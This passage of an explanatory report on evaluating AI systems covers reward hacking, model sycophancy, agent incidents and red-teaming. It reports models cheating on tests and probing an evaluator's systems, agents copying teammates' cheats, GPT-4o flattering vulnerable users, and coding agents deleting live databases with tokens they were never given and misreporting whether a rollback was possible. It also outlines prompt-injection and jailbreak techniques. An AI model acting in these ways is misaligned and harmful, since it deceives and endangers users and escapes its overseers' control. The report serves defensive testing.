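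Misbehaviour can also become more severe while its rate stays the same. AISI gives models hacking exercises with strict limits on what they may attack, and every model it checked tried to cheat in some of them. Most attempts were familiar, such as searching the internet for the solution. But in one exercise, which a set-up mistake had made impossible, a model wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to break into AISI's testing system. The attempt set off a security alert and did no damage. That run counts the same as a web search in a table of cheating rates. AISI expects such cases to become more dangerous as models become more capable, even if the models cheat no more often.

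So a company should set at least two limits before it sees any results. The airline might block the release if the agent fails to mention cash in more than 1% of cancelled-flight runs. If money goes to a stranger in even one run, the airline might block the release until its engineers can explain what happened.

### When the grader makes mistakes

With thousands of runs, the airline will probably use an AI model to look for violations, and the grader's own errors can easily outnumber them. Suppose the agent breaks a rule in 1% of runs. The grader catches 90% of the violations and wrongly flags 2% of the clean runs. In 10,000 runs, this happens:

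| | Violation | Clean run | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 198 | 288 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,702 | 9,712 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The grader flags 2.9% of runs as violations, nearly three times the true rate, and more than two-thirds of those flags are false. As with the sepsis alerts, this happens because clean runs are so common. The grader would flag 2% of runs even for an agent that never committed a violation, so an airline with a limit of 1% would never release any agent.

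If the airline knows how often the grader errs, it can work backwards:

true rate = (reported rate − false-flag rate) / (catch rate − false-flag rate)

With these numbers, (0.0288 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02) = 0.01, or 1%.

The correction is accurate only if the error rates used in it are accurate. Suppose the grader wrongly flags 2% of clean runs. The formula gives a violation rate of 0.4% if the airline believes that figure is 2.5%, and 1.6% if it believes it is 1.5%. To measure the false-flag rate, someone has to check the grader on runs known to be clean. With 500 of those runs, the margin of error is about 1.2 percentage points, which is larger than the violation rate the airline is trying to find.

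It is usually better to have people read all 288 flagged runs. They discard the 198 false alarms and keep the 90 violations, and the airline divides 90 by the catch rate of 90% to estimate that there were 100 violations in total. At three minutes a transcript, this takes about two working days. NIST similarly had people confirm every case it reported when it looked for cheating in its past test results.

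Reading the flagged runs doesn't reveal the violations that the grader missed. Vaid also had a random 10% of unflagged submissions checked, but in the airline example a sample that size would contain about 970 runs and, on average, only one missed violation. AISI instead tested its grader on cheating that people had already found. This gives a usable catch rate if new violations resemble the old ones, though AISI still treats its results as a minimum.

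How well an AI grader performs depends on the behaviour and on how much work goes into the grader. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), in *EvilGenie*, found that an AI judge was highly effective at spotting clear-cut cheating on programming tasks, and that extra hidden tests added little. Vaid used an automatic detector to pick out suspected cheating for closer reading. In the first experiment, 78% of its flags were correct, rising to more than 99% after a revision. However, the readers who checked the flags were AI models, so any mistake they shared would have gone unnoticed.

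The airline's grader should check the database log, which shows whether the agent opened the flight record, rather than rely on the agent's own account. AISI found that models did not reliably admit to cheating when asked, and described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often did not mention the cheating either.

### Cheating rates across current models

The startup Gray Swan published an independent comparison of one such tendency in December 2026. Its Frontier Hazard Tracker includes a test of reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in how work is checked in order to pass without doing the work. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports the rates across 25 scenarios:

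| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

OpenAI and Anthropic models took the top seven places, and several models that anyone can download and run were among the worst.

The difference between 0.8% and 62.8% is far too large to be luck, and a company choosing a model for unsupervised work should take it seriously. Small differences are less reliable because the evaluation has only 25 scenarios, however many times each is run, and a different set might put GPT-6.2 Astra and the Claude models in another order. The scenarios also all contain an opportunity to cheat, so the results don't mean that Gemini 3.8 Flash cheats on 62.8% of ordinary jobs.

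Gray Swan argues that the target rate of cheating should be very close to 0%. As quoted in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, it says that agents get opportunities to cheat many times a day, so even a low rate adds up to frequent dishonesty. It traces the habit to training, because a model that earns its reward whenever its work gets through a check may learn to fool the check and leave the work undone. AISI's results fit this explanation. More capable models did not cheat consistently more or less than weaker ones, and AISI concludes that how a developer trains a model matters a great deal. A deployer therefore cannot assume that a more capable new model will also be more honest.

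### One agent and many

Each of these tests gives one agent one task. Companies increasingly run many agents that read each other's work, and Vaid tested how this affects cheating. The study included 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each model session that submitted work as one agent.

Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so a correct program would fail it. The instructions forbade any trick to pass that test and told the agent to stop and explain if it could not finish the task properly. In the team experiments, agents could also open a file containing their teammates' submitted code, usually with a label showing whether the system had accepted it. The label was automatic, and code that passed the visible tests counted as accepted.

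The results below are for OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, which Vaid used in most of the experiments. They come from separate experiments, so small differences between rows mean little.

| What the agent had seen | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, working alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A sentence saying that code which passes the visible tests is accepted | 44% |
| A teammate's cheat, labelled as accepted | 94% |
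| The same label, with a note that an audit had reversed it | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |

Vaid considers two explanations. Agents may treat the accepted label as permission, which would explain why they respond differently to identical code when the label changes. The sentence about acceptance also led many agents to cheat when they had no example to copy. Or the teammate's code may show agents how to pass a test that honest code cannot pass, which would explain why so many copied cheats that the system had rejected. Both explanations are probably right, so a company that rejects bad work but leaves it where other agents can read it addresses only the first.

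Warnings helped if they came early. When an honest agent warned the team chat about the faulty test, 20% of agents cheated if the teammate's cheat had no label, and 82% cheated if the system had already accepted the teammate's cheat.

Vaid planted a single cheater in each network of 256 agents. Each agent could see the work of six neighbours, and none of the work had a label. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But when the same networks went on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. Whether cheating spreads through a group evidently depends on the task as well as on what neighbours do.

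The behaviour also depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid doesn't treat this as a settled ranking, because another team found that an earlier Claude model copied its teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. The 94% figure doesn't predict how a team of refund agents would behave, because every task was a programming problem that an honest agent could not finish, and in most experiments the researcher supplied the first cheat.

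The comparison with 7% still matters to anyone who relies on single-agent tests, because the model and the rule were the same in both cases and an evaluator who tested the agent alone would have called cheating rare. The evaluator could not have corrected the single-agent rate to get the group rate, since a group can behave much worse than its members do alone or, as on the second network problem, no worse.

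The airline's agents might share a case log so that each can see how the others handled similar requests. If the log marks a case "resolved" when the customer stops writing, that label will also go to refunds that an agent paid without checking the flight record. The airline can test whether seeing such a case makes an agent more likely to skip the check. It can add one to a copy of the log, run the agent on 500 new requests with the case in the log and 500 without it, and compare how often the agent skips the check.

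## Harm from behaviour that nobody had tested

OpenAI's written rules for its models, the Model Spec, prohibited flattering users. In April 2025 the company released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. None of the release tests had measured flattery, and the updated model flattered users so much that OpenAI had to withdraw the update within days.

### Five days in April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on May 2, gives the company's account of the failure. OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Staff watched early use over the weekend, and by Sunday they saw that the model was behaving badly. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday, April 28, they began restoring the previous version, which took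 about 24 hours. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to the company's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI wrote that the update, besides flattering users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects examples that users reported. One user told ChatGPT that they had stopped taking medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls, and it replied that it was proud of them for speaking so clearly. Another said that after an hour's conversation ChatGPT insisted they were a divine messenger. These reports don't show how many people acted on such replies.

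### How thumbs-up data changed the model

OpenAI trains its updates partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes replies to a prompt, several reward signals rate them on whether they are correct, helpful, safe and liked by users, and training makes replies like the highly rated ones more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users sometimes favour the more agreeable reply, and OpenAI believes the changes as a whole weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

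A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. A user describes a poor business plan. An honest reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on thumbs-up, while a flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.9. If thumbs-up makes up 20% of the total, the honest reply scores higher overall, 0.72 to 0.58. At 40%, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.66 to 0.64, and training starts to push the model towards flattery, even though the main signal's scores for both replies have not changed.

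The new signal was probably not the only cause. The update also changed how the model used memory and more recent data. OpenAI had tested the changes separately and each had looked beneficial, but it thinks they may have made the model sycophantic when combined. Georgetown Law quotes an OpenAI model designer as saying that the update also launched with a system message that had unintended effects.

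### Good results on the tests that existed

OpenAI also checked the combined model before releasing it:

| Check | What it covered | Result for this update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Fixed sets of questions on maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Expert testing | Staff who know the Model Spec talk to the model and judge how it feels | Some testers felt the behaviour was slightly off |
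| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm that a malicious user could do, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | No problem mentioned in the review |
| A/B tests | A small number of users try the new version, and OpenAI compares their ratings, preferences and usage | Users liked it |

The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this fault. It relied partly on thumbs-up ratings, which OpenAI had just trained the model to earn. If users reward flattery, a more flattering model will do better in both training and the test. The test could therefore show that the training had worked, but not whether the replies were good for users.

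The expert testers came closer to catching the sycophancy, because they worried about the model's tone and style even though they were not explicitly checking for it. OpenAI then gave more weight to the good metrics than to a few people's unease, which it described in its review as "the wrong call".

OpenAI also states that it had no release evaluation that tracked sycophancy. Its researchers were working on related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but that work had not become part of the release process. This is a documented omission, the strongest grade of evidence, but it covers only sycophancy. OpenAI had tested the update in at least four other ways.

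### Whether a sycophancy test would have stopped the release

Testing for sycophancy would have taken OpenAI little effort. A tester can ask a factual question twice, with the user leaning towards a different answer each time, and check whether the facts in the reply change. Georgetown Law lists two public sets of sycophancy tests, one of them from Anthropic. OpenAI would also have needed to write some tests of its own, because a model whose facts stay the same may still congratulate someone on stopping their medication.

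OpenAI could also have compared the new version with the previous one, so it didn't have to decide in advance how much flattery is too much. If it had given each version 200 prompts and the share of flattering replies had risen from 10% to 25%, the margin of error on that 15-point difference would have been about 7 points. Since OpenAI's staff could see the problem after a weekend of ordinary use, a comparison of this size would very probably have found it.

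A poor sycophancy score might not have stopped the release. The tests that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users. OpenAI also measured hallucination and deception, but used those results more to track progress than to hold back a model. It might have set the sycophancy score aside as it did the testers' unease, especially since the user trial had gone well.

OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is human judgement and the A/B tests look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to the release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes let volunteers try updates early, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations. In July 2025 Georgetown Law noted that outsiders could not check whether OpenAI had done these things.

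### The lawsuits against OpenAI

People who say that ChatGPT harmed them or their relatives have since sued OpenAI, and many blame sycophancy. In February 2026, a California judge agreed to coordinate twelve of the suits (San Francisco Superior Court, *Order Re*, 2026). The plaintiffs allege in their memorandum that OpenAI released ChatGPT without reasonable safety testing, and they list "heightened sycophancy" among the features that made users dependent on it. By December 1, 2026, the number of coordinated suits had reached 33, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

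State governments have sued too. Florida filed in June 2026, and the attorneys general of eight more states filed on October 14. The eight complaints accuse OpenAI of rushing from one model to the next with too little safety testing and of using sycophancy to keep people engaged (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026).

OpenAI denies responsibility. It attributed the harm to Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, to his misuse of ChatGPT, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*. It also argues that ChatGPT is a service, which would exempt it from the strict rules on defective products. The coordinated cases were still pending at the start of December. In April a federal judge let one suit over a murder-suicide go ahead alongside a related case in the state court, Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming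 ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports. In August the judge overseeing the coordinated cases approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). Neither ruling decided whether OpenAI had tested its models properly.

These claims are allegations. The litigation centres on the original launch of GPT-4o in May 2024, according to IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing*. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety testing into one week so that it could launch a day before a Google event. Most of the claims are not about the April 2025 update, which was live for less than a week.

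OpenAI's admission supports a small part of the lawsuits' claims. If sycophancy tests were still not part of the release process by May 2025, the first version of GPT-4o presumably went out without one. That doesn't establish that OpenAI cut its other testing to a week, or that a sycophancy test would have saved anyone. One of the suits concerns Alice Carrier, who died at 24 after confiding in ChatGPT over 18 months. A test that scores single replies does not reproduce a conversation of that length, and OpenAI conceded in its first statement that it had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

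### The upgrade to an eating-disorder chatbot

OpenAI knew what it was releasing, but the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity, says that the supplier of its chatbot changed the software without telling the charity.

The charity had paid for researchers to build Tessa, a chatbot meant to help prevent eating disorders. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, a psychologist who helped lead the team, told NPR that they had written every reply in advance because AI was not ready for these users. The team tested that version. In 2022 Cass, the company that ran Tessa for the charity free of charge, upgraded its systems and added a generative AI question-and-answer feature. Tessa could now compose replies that no clinician had seen, so the researchers' results no longer applied to the chatbot people were using.

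In May 2023 the charity NEDA was closing its telephone helpline and promoting its chatbot, Tessa. Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had struggled with an eating disorder for years, asked Tessa how it supported people like her. Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023) recounts that Tessa first mentioned "healthy eating habits" and, when she asked for details, gave her a weekly weight-loss target and a daily calorie limit. *NEDA Suspends AI Chatbot for Giving Harmful Eating Disorder Advice* (2023) adds that Tessa recommended measuring body fat, and that the charity at first dismissed Maxwell's claims. NEDA took Tessa down on May 30, less than a day after she sent it screenshots.

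The two organisations disagree about whether NEDA had allowed the change. NEDA's chief executive said Cass had never told the charity about it and that the charity would not have approved it. In a statement to Cheddar, the charity said the arrangement left "zero opportunity for generative programming". The head of Cass replied that the contract covered the upgrade. Both organisations apologised.

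Another eating-disorder charity had already reported in October 2022 that Tessa was telling people to swap "unhealthy" snacks for fruit. Cass removed the wording but said it came from the prewritten script; Fitzsimmons-Craft denied that her team had written it. Cass also described a second complaint, early in 2023, about an answer from the new feature, and said it had dealt with that one right away. Deleting a bad line from a script removes the advice, but a generative model can give the same advice in other words, so someone needed to test the whole feature after the second complaint.

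Neither NEDA nor Cass mentioned any test of the new feature in its account to NPR. If NEDA didn't know the feature existed, it cannot have set out to test it, though it could still have tried Tessa before promoting it. Cass may have run tests it has not described. The claim that nobody tested the upgrade is therefore an inference from the failure, but a fairly strong one, because the fault appeared in response to about the most ordinary question a user could ask.

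Tessa might well have passed a general safety test, since many healthy adults get the same advice from a diet plan. To recognise the harm, a grader had to know who would be reading the advice. One specialist asking the upgraded chatbot 20 plain questions would probably have found the problem. Keeping the prewritten replies would have been safer still, because an expert can read every one before anyone uses them.

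### Agents that deleted live databases

A chatbot's bad advice does harm only if someone follows it, but an agent with write access, meaning permission to change or delete data, can do harm directly.

Replit sells an AI agent that builds software for its customers. In July 2025 one customer, Jason Lemkin, posted that the agent had deleted his company's database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change anything. According to SFist (2025), his instructions had also required the agent to show him every proposed change before making it. The agent then told him that a rollback, which restores an earlier copy of the data, would not work. He tried one anyway and recovered the data, Fortune (2025) reports.

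Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion, called it "unacceptable" and wrote that it should never have been possible. The company offered Lemkin a refund. It began to separate each customer's development database, where the agent tries things out, from the production database that runs the live business. It also improved its rollback system and started work on a mode in which the agent can plan changes but not make them.

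Nine months later PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car-rental businesses, lost its production database. Its founder, Jer Crane, gave his account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. He was using Cursor, a coding agent, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as the model. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* dates the deletion to April 24, 2026, and describes the agent's task as routine work in a staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes.

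The agent ran into a login credential that did not match. It found an access token, a kind of password for programs, and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, which hosted PocketOS's data. The volume held the live data and the recent backups. According to The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”*, PocketOS had not realised that the token allowed this. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the deletion took nine seconds and the outage that followed lasted 30 hours. PocketOS eventually got its data back.

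In both cases the customer asked the agent to explain itself, and the agent produced something like a confession. Lemkin's agent wrote that it had "panicked", and Crane's listed the safety rules it had broken. These texts are poor evidence of why the agents acted as they did, because a model asked to explain an action writes a plausible reason whether or not it is the real one. The Verge advises caution about the PocketOS story for this reason. The evidence that the deletion happened doesn't depend on the confession.

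### Bad advice inside Meta

In March 2026 an AI agent at Meta contributed to a data exposure without deleting or changing anything. According to the AI Incident Database, an engineer followed technical steps that the agent had proposed, and for almost two hours employees could see company and user data they were not authorised to see. *Meta AI agent exposes sensitive data in internal leak* (Knowles, 2026) reports that the exposure set off a high-level internal alert and that Meta confirmed the agent's guidance was faulty. Meta replied that the agent had only given an answer.

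Meta's reply fairly corrects the headlines about a rogue AI, and it changes which test was relevant. Wrong technical advice is mainly a failure of capability. A behavioural test would check whether the agent warns people when the steps it suggests would give more people access to data. The reply is less reassuring about Meta's safeguards, because a person stood between the agent and the data and still carried out the faulty instructions.

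### What tests, permissions and backups could each have done

| Incident | What a behavioural test could have measured | What could have limited the harm without one |
|---|---|---|
| Replit | How often the agent changes data during a code freeze | Separate development and production databases |
| PocketOS | How often the agent uses a token that nobody gave it for the task | A token that worked only in staging; backups that the same command could not reach |
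| Meta | How often the agent warns that a step will expose data | A second person's approval for changes to who can see data |

None of these incidents shows that a company skipped a test. Replit listed its repairs but did not say what it had tested beforehand. Four companies were involved in the PocketOS deletion, including Anthropic, which made the model, and any of them may have tested agents for this behaviour. The evidence in all three cases is therefore of the weakest grade. The same is true of most reported accidents with agents, because the customer who publishes the story sees the damage but does not know what the supplier tested.

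Even a proper test could have missed the PocketOS fault, because a few hundred runs can easily miss a rare fault. Testers can improve their odds by deliberately creating a situation that could trigger it. For example, an airline could leave an administrator's password in a file that its refund agent reads, break the normal login, and count how often the agent uses the password. But testers have to think of the situation first, and PocketOS did not know what its token could do.

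A token restricted to staging would have protected the live data whatever the agent did. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* attributes the failure to overly broad access. Permissions were also the first thing Replit changed. They are easier to check than an agent's behaviour, since an engineer can try to delete a dummy database with the agent's credentials and see whether the command succeeds.

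The harm from a deletion depends on the backups. Replit's customer recovered his data with a working rollback. PocketOS's recent backups were on the volume that the agent deleted, so they were lost with the original data. A company can test beforehand whether its backups would survive such a deletion, by restoring its system from them as if the main storage had gone.

Tighter permissions make an agent less useful, because an agent that can only plan leaves the customer to make the changes. They also don't prevent an agent from giving people false information. Separate databases would have saved Lemkin's data, but the agent could still have told him, wrongly, that a rollback was impossible, and a less persistent customer might have believed it. A behavioural test can catch that fault. The tester deletes some data in a practice system, asks the agent whether the data can be recovered, and compares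 the answer with what the system can do.

The harm from GPT-4o lay in its replies, so there was no permission to remove. OpenAI restored the previous version of the model, the equivalent of a backup, in about a day. By then, the update had already given people advice about their medication, anger and plans.

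## Adversarial red-teaming: what a hostile person can make the system do

The agents at Replit and PocketOS deleted databases without anyone attacking them. But an airline's refund agent pays out money, and anyone who opens the website can use it, so someone will eventually try to use it to cheat the airline. A red team tries this first, on a copy of the system.

Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace the term "red team" to the Prussian army, which in 1812 adopted a war game with blue pieces for its own troops and red ones for the enemy. In the 1980s the US National Security Agency began using red teams to test classified computer systems. Capability and behavioural evaluations mostly sample requests that resemble real ones and estimate how often the system goes wrong. A red team instead looks for the requests that make the system behave worst, and mainly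 produces a list of attacks that work.

### Who attacks and what they want

Microsoft's red team had tested more than 100 AI products by October 2024. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) explains how the team plans its work. For each product, it writes a threat model, which describes the system under test, the person the team is imitating, the methods that person would use, the weakness they would exploit and the harm that would follow. The team starts with the harm and works back to the ways someone could cause it, because this makes the findings more likely to concern a real risk.

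For the airline, the worst results are probably money paid to the wrong person and a leak of passengers' details. Working back from those gives a short list of attackers:

| Attacker | What they can reach | What they want |
|---|---|---|
| Customer with a non-refundable ticket | The chat window and the public fare rules | A refund that the rules forbid |
| Fraudster with stolen booking details | The chat window, through many accounts | Other people's refunds |
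| Stranger without a booking | Any document or web page that the agent reads | Passengers' names and travel plans |
| Employee or contractor | The agent's instructions and case log | Money, or revenge on the airline |

The last row is easy to leave out. Majumdar and colleagues note that most AI experts don't consider insiders at all.

The list also limits what each tester may use. A tester playing the first customer should not see the agent's private instructions, but should read the fare rules, as the attacking program did in the τ-bench airline experiment. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* recommends imitating the relevant person realistically. Prompts meant to represent an inexperienced attacker should show that inexperience, and testers can take them from recorded conversations with such people.

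Microsoft's team also plays users who mean no harm, such as a person in distress who turns to a chatbot. Bullwinkel and colleagues think a harmful reply is probably worse when an innocent user triggers it than when an attacker has worked to get it. This report classes such tests as behavioural, but the airline would want to know about the fault whichever team found it.

### Where outside text gets in

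Next, the testers list every place where text written by an outsider reaches the model. Besides messages in the chat window, the refund agent may read a cancellation notice that a customer uploads, the "special requests" field in a booking, a partner airline's web page or an email from a travel agency.

These places matter because a language model receives the company's instructions, the user's request and whatever its tools have fetched as a single input, and it cannot reliably tell which parts are instructions and which are only material to work on. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in that material, and the model follows them as if its user had given them. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), calls this "agent hijacking" when the target is an agent, and describes it as the latest form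 of an old security problem in which a computer system fails to separate trusted instructions from untrusted data.

A chatbot that reads a web page with hidden instructions may give its user a false summary. An agent that can also act may carry out the instructions, using permissions the attacker never had. In an example from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a user asks an agent only to summarise an inbox, but one email contains hidden instructions to forward the user's recent messages. An attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes and reach every agent that summarises one of them. Anthropic considers any agent exposed if it can both read private data and act for its user.

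For each place where outside text reaches the agent, the airline can ask what would happen if the person who wrote the text controlled the agent completely. Bullwinkel and colleagues similarly recommend assuming that a model given untrusted text may produce any output, including any private information in its input. Asking this often leads to a fix before anyone has tried an attack. For example, the agent doesn't need the "special requests" field to decide on a refund, so the airline can stop sending it to the model.

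### Attacks by hand and by program

The simplest attack on the refund agent is to lie about the flight. Some attackers claim to be staff, or write text that looks like new instructions from the company. Others imitate the model's reasoning so that the model appears to have already approved the request, or pretend that the conversation has restarted under different rules. An attacker can also spread a request over many messages that each look harmless, or put it in an image or a code that a filter doesn't recognise.

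Academic researchers have developed elaborate attacks that use the model's internal calculations to find the wording most likely to work. These attacks usually require full access to the model, which most commercial products don't give. Microsoft's team found that basic methods often work as well and sometimes better. One image-reading model usually refused when the testers typed a request for illegal content but often complied when they placed the same kind of request on a picture.

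A better model can be easier to attack in some ways. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that a small model may not understand an encoded instruction that a larger one can read and follow. Among Microsoft's Phi-3 models, the larger ones generally followed users' instructions better, which is useful but may also make them more likely to follow malicious ones. An airline that upgrades its model should therefore repeat its earlier test attacks and add some that the previous model was too weak to understand.

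Some weaknesses are in the software around the model. Microsoft's team found that a video-processing product used an outdated component, which could let a specially made video file reach the company's internal systems. Any competent security tester could have found this without knowing anything about AI. In another operation, the testers combined several weaknesses to get users' private data. They got the model to reveal which internal functions it could call, then used prompt injection to make it write a script that called them.

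Programs can try far more attacks than people can. Microsoft's free tool PyRIT generates variations on a prompt, runs multi-step attacks, scores the replies, and can repeat an attack to estimate how often it succeeds. Human testers decide which harms to look for and notice harms that nobody had listed. They also have to judge replies on subjects such as medicine, where Microsoft found AI graders less reliable.

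Red-teamers can work from a detailed plan or from a goal, and UK AISI does both. In scenario-based probing, an expert checks whether the model will help with each step of a particular crime. In goal-based probing, the expert starts with an aim, such as making a lot of money, and sees how far the model can advance it. For the airline, a fraud investigator could spend one day trying known refund scams and another trying to get money out of the agent by any means.

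### Recording, fixing and testing again

When an attack works, the tester saves the whole conversation, the agent's configuration and the database log, then repeats the attack. Bullwinkel and colleagues explain that a single harmful reply doesn't show how likely the reply is, what caused it or which other prompts would produce it. To test an image generator for gender bias, for example, their team sent it each prompt 50 times.

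The engineers then look for a fix that doesn't depend on the model's judgement. If a customer got money with a false story about a cancelled flight, the engineers can make the refund tool check the flight record. If the agent revealed another passenger's booking, they can limit its database access to the logged-in customer's records. Some attacks have no such fix. If an attack gets the agent to promise a discount that doesn't exist, the airline can only change the agent's instructions, filter its replies or use another model.

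After the engineers attempt a fix, the testers repeat the original attack and try several variations on it to check whether the weakness is gone or only one wording is blocked. They also rerun the ordinary capability tests to check whether the agent now refuses requests from honest customers. Microsoft put its Phi-3 models through several rounds of attack and repair, which its team calls break-fix cycles.

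A model trained to resist attacks may learn to recognise only the attacks in its training, so its developer also needs to test it with attacks it wasn't trained on. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests with jailbreaks, prompts designed to get a model to give help it would normally refuse. Half the prompts in the fixed tests came from an attacking program that OpenAI had kept out of the training.

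### How the number of tries changes the rate

The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts, or of attack goals, that succeed. Suppose an attack on the refund agent works 1% of the time. If p is the chance of success on each try and n is the number of independent tries, then:

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt to attack an airline's AI system has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The chance is about 10% with 10 attempts and 95% with 300, so the attack is likely to succeed if the airline lets people keep trying.

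Tries are independent when earlier results don't affect the next one, as with throws of a die. Repeated attacks often do worse than the formula for independent tries predicts, because some attacks never work against a particular system. VentureBeat reports figures from a February 2026 Anthropic system card in which a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. At that rate, eight independent tries would raise the chance of at least one success to about 79%, but in the test it took 200 attempts to reach 78.6%. With safeguards, the success rate after 200 attempts was 57.1%.

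A real fraudster can also succeed much more often than the formula predicts, because each refusal helps them work out which part of the story to change. When a story works, they can use it again or post it online. If testers try 100 different stories and one succeeds, they will report a success rate of 1%, but that story may work every time, in which case the airline would pay everyone who copies it.

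The airline can make repeated attempts harder by limiting how often one person can ask and by having an employee review accounts whose requests are often refused. Anthropic notes that repeated attempts increase an attacker's chance of being caught. These measures help less against prompt injection, where an attacker can plant the same text in many places without ever contacting the airline.

### New attacks in the US hijacking evaluation

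CAISI's evaluation, published in January 2025, measured how much the success rate of attacks depends on the attackers' effort. It used AgentDojo, a public test of simulated office, travel, messaging and banking tasks built by researchers at ETH Zurich. In each run, the agent works on a legitimate task and comes across text containing an attack. The attack succeeds if the agent carries out the attacker's task.

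The agent ran on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was then among the most resistant models on this test. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. Red-teamers from CAISI and UK AISI then developed new attacks for this model on some of the office tasks and tested them on others they had held back. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, so an attacker might not need to know much about the system.

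The model is long out of date, but the difference between 11% and 81% still shows that standard attack sets can understate how vulnerable an agent is. A company that had run only the existing attacks would have concluded that its agent resisted nearly nine in ten attacks.

CAISI also tried each attack 25 times on five of the attackers' tasks. The average success rate rose from 57% for a single try to 80% for at least one success in 25 tries. If every try had had an independent 57% chance of working, nearly every attack would have succeeded at least once, so some attacks must have been much less likely to work than others.

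The five tasks also differed greatly in the harm they would do. One was sending a harmless email to a stranger, while another was stealing a user's largest files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. CAISI recommends reporting each task separately, since an average can hide a rare success that would do great damage.

### Twenty-two models in a public competition

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports the results of a public competition that Gray Swan and UK AISI held in March and April 2025, with prizes worth $171,800. Almost 2,000 people attacked agents built on 22 models from the leading developers, in 44 invented workplaces with simulated tools. One agent acted as a medical clerk with access to 100 patients' records, and the attackers had to make it reveal another patient's. Another sold insulin under a legal price limit of $35 a vial, and they had to get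 it to charge $350 or more.

The attackers in the competition made about 1.8 million attempts, of which more than 62,000, or about 3.4%, succeeded. The paper's main measure counts sessions instead of attempts and gives a success rate of 12.7%. Measured by goals, the rate was 100%, because the attackers made every model commit every type of violation they were aiming for. All three rates describe the same competition, so a success rate means little unless readers also know what it counts.

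Attacks hidden in material the agent read succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed into the chat. The gap was widest for forbidden actions, where the rates were 36.8% and 4.2%. The two kinds of attack didn't always have the same goals, which may explain part of the difference. Still, a company that tests only attacks typed into the chat is probably missing the kind that is more likely to succeed.

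The researchers then selected 4,700 of the successful attacks and ran them on 19 models, including some that had not been in the competition. A single try produced violations for 20% to 60% of the goals, depending on the model. Within 10 to 100 tries, most models had failed on nearly all the goals. More capable models were not consistently harder to break.

CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a later Gray Swan contest that focused on prompt injection. More than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts on 13 models, and again succeeded against every model at least once. The models differed sharply in how many attacks succeeded, so the choice of model still matters. Attacks that worked on the more resistant models often worked on weaker ones too, while the reverse was much less likely. An airline with a less resistant model should therefore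 assume that attacks developed against the most resistant models will also work on its own.

### Prompt-injection results from September 2026

Developers now publish prompt-injection results in system cards, which describe the tests they ran on a new model. Two cards from September 2026 use a Gray Swan benchmark of about 1,800 attacks from that year's competitions. The table shows the estimated chance that at least one of 15 tries succeeds.

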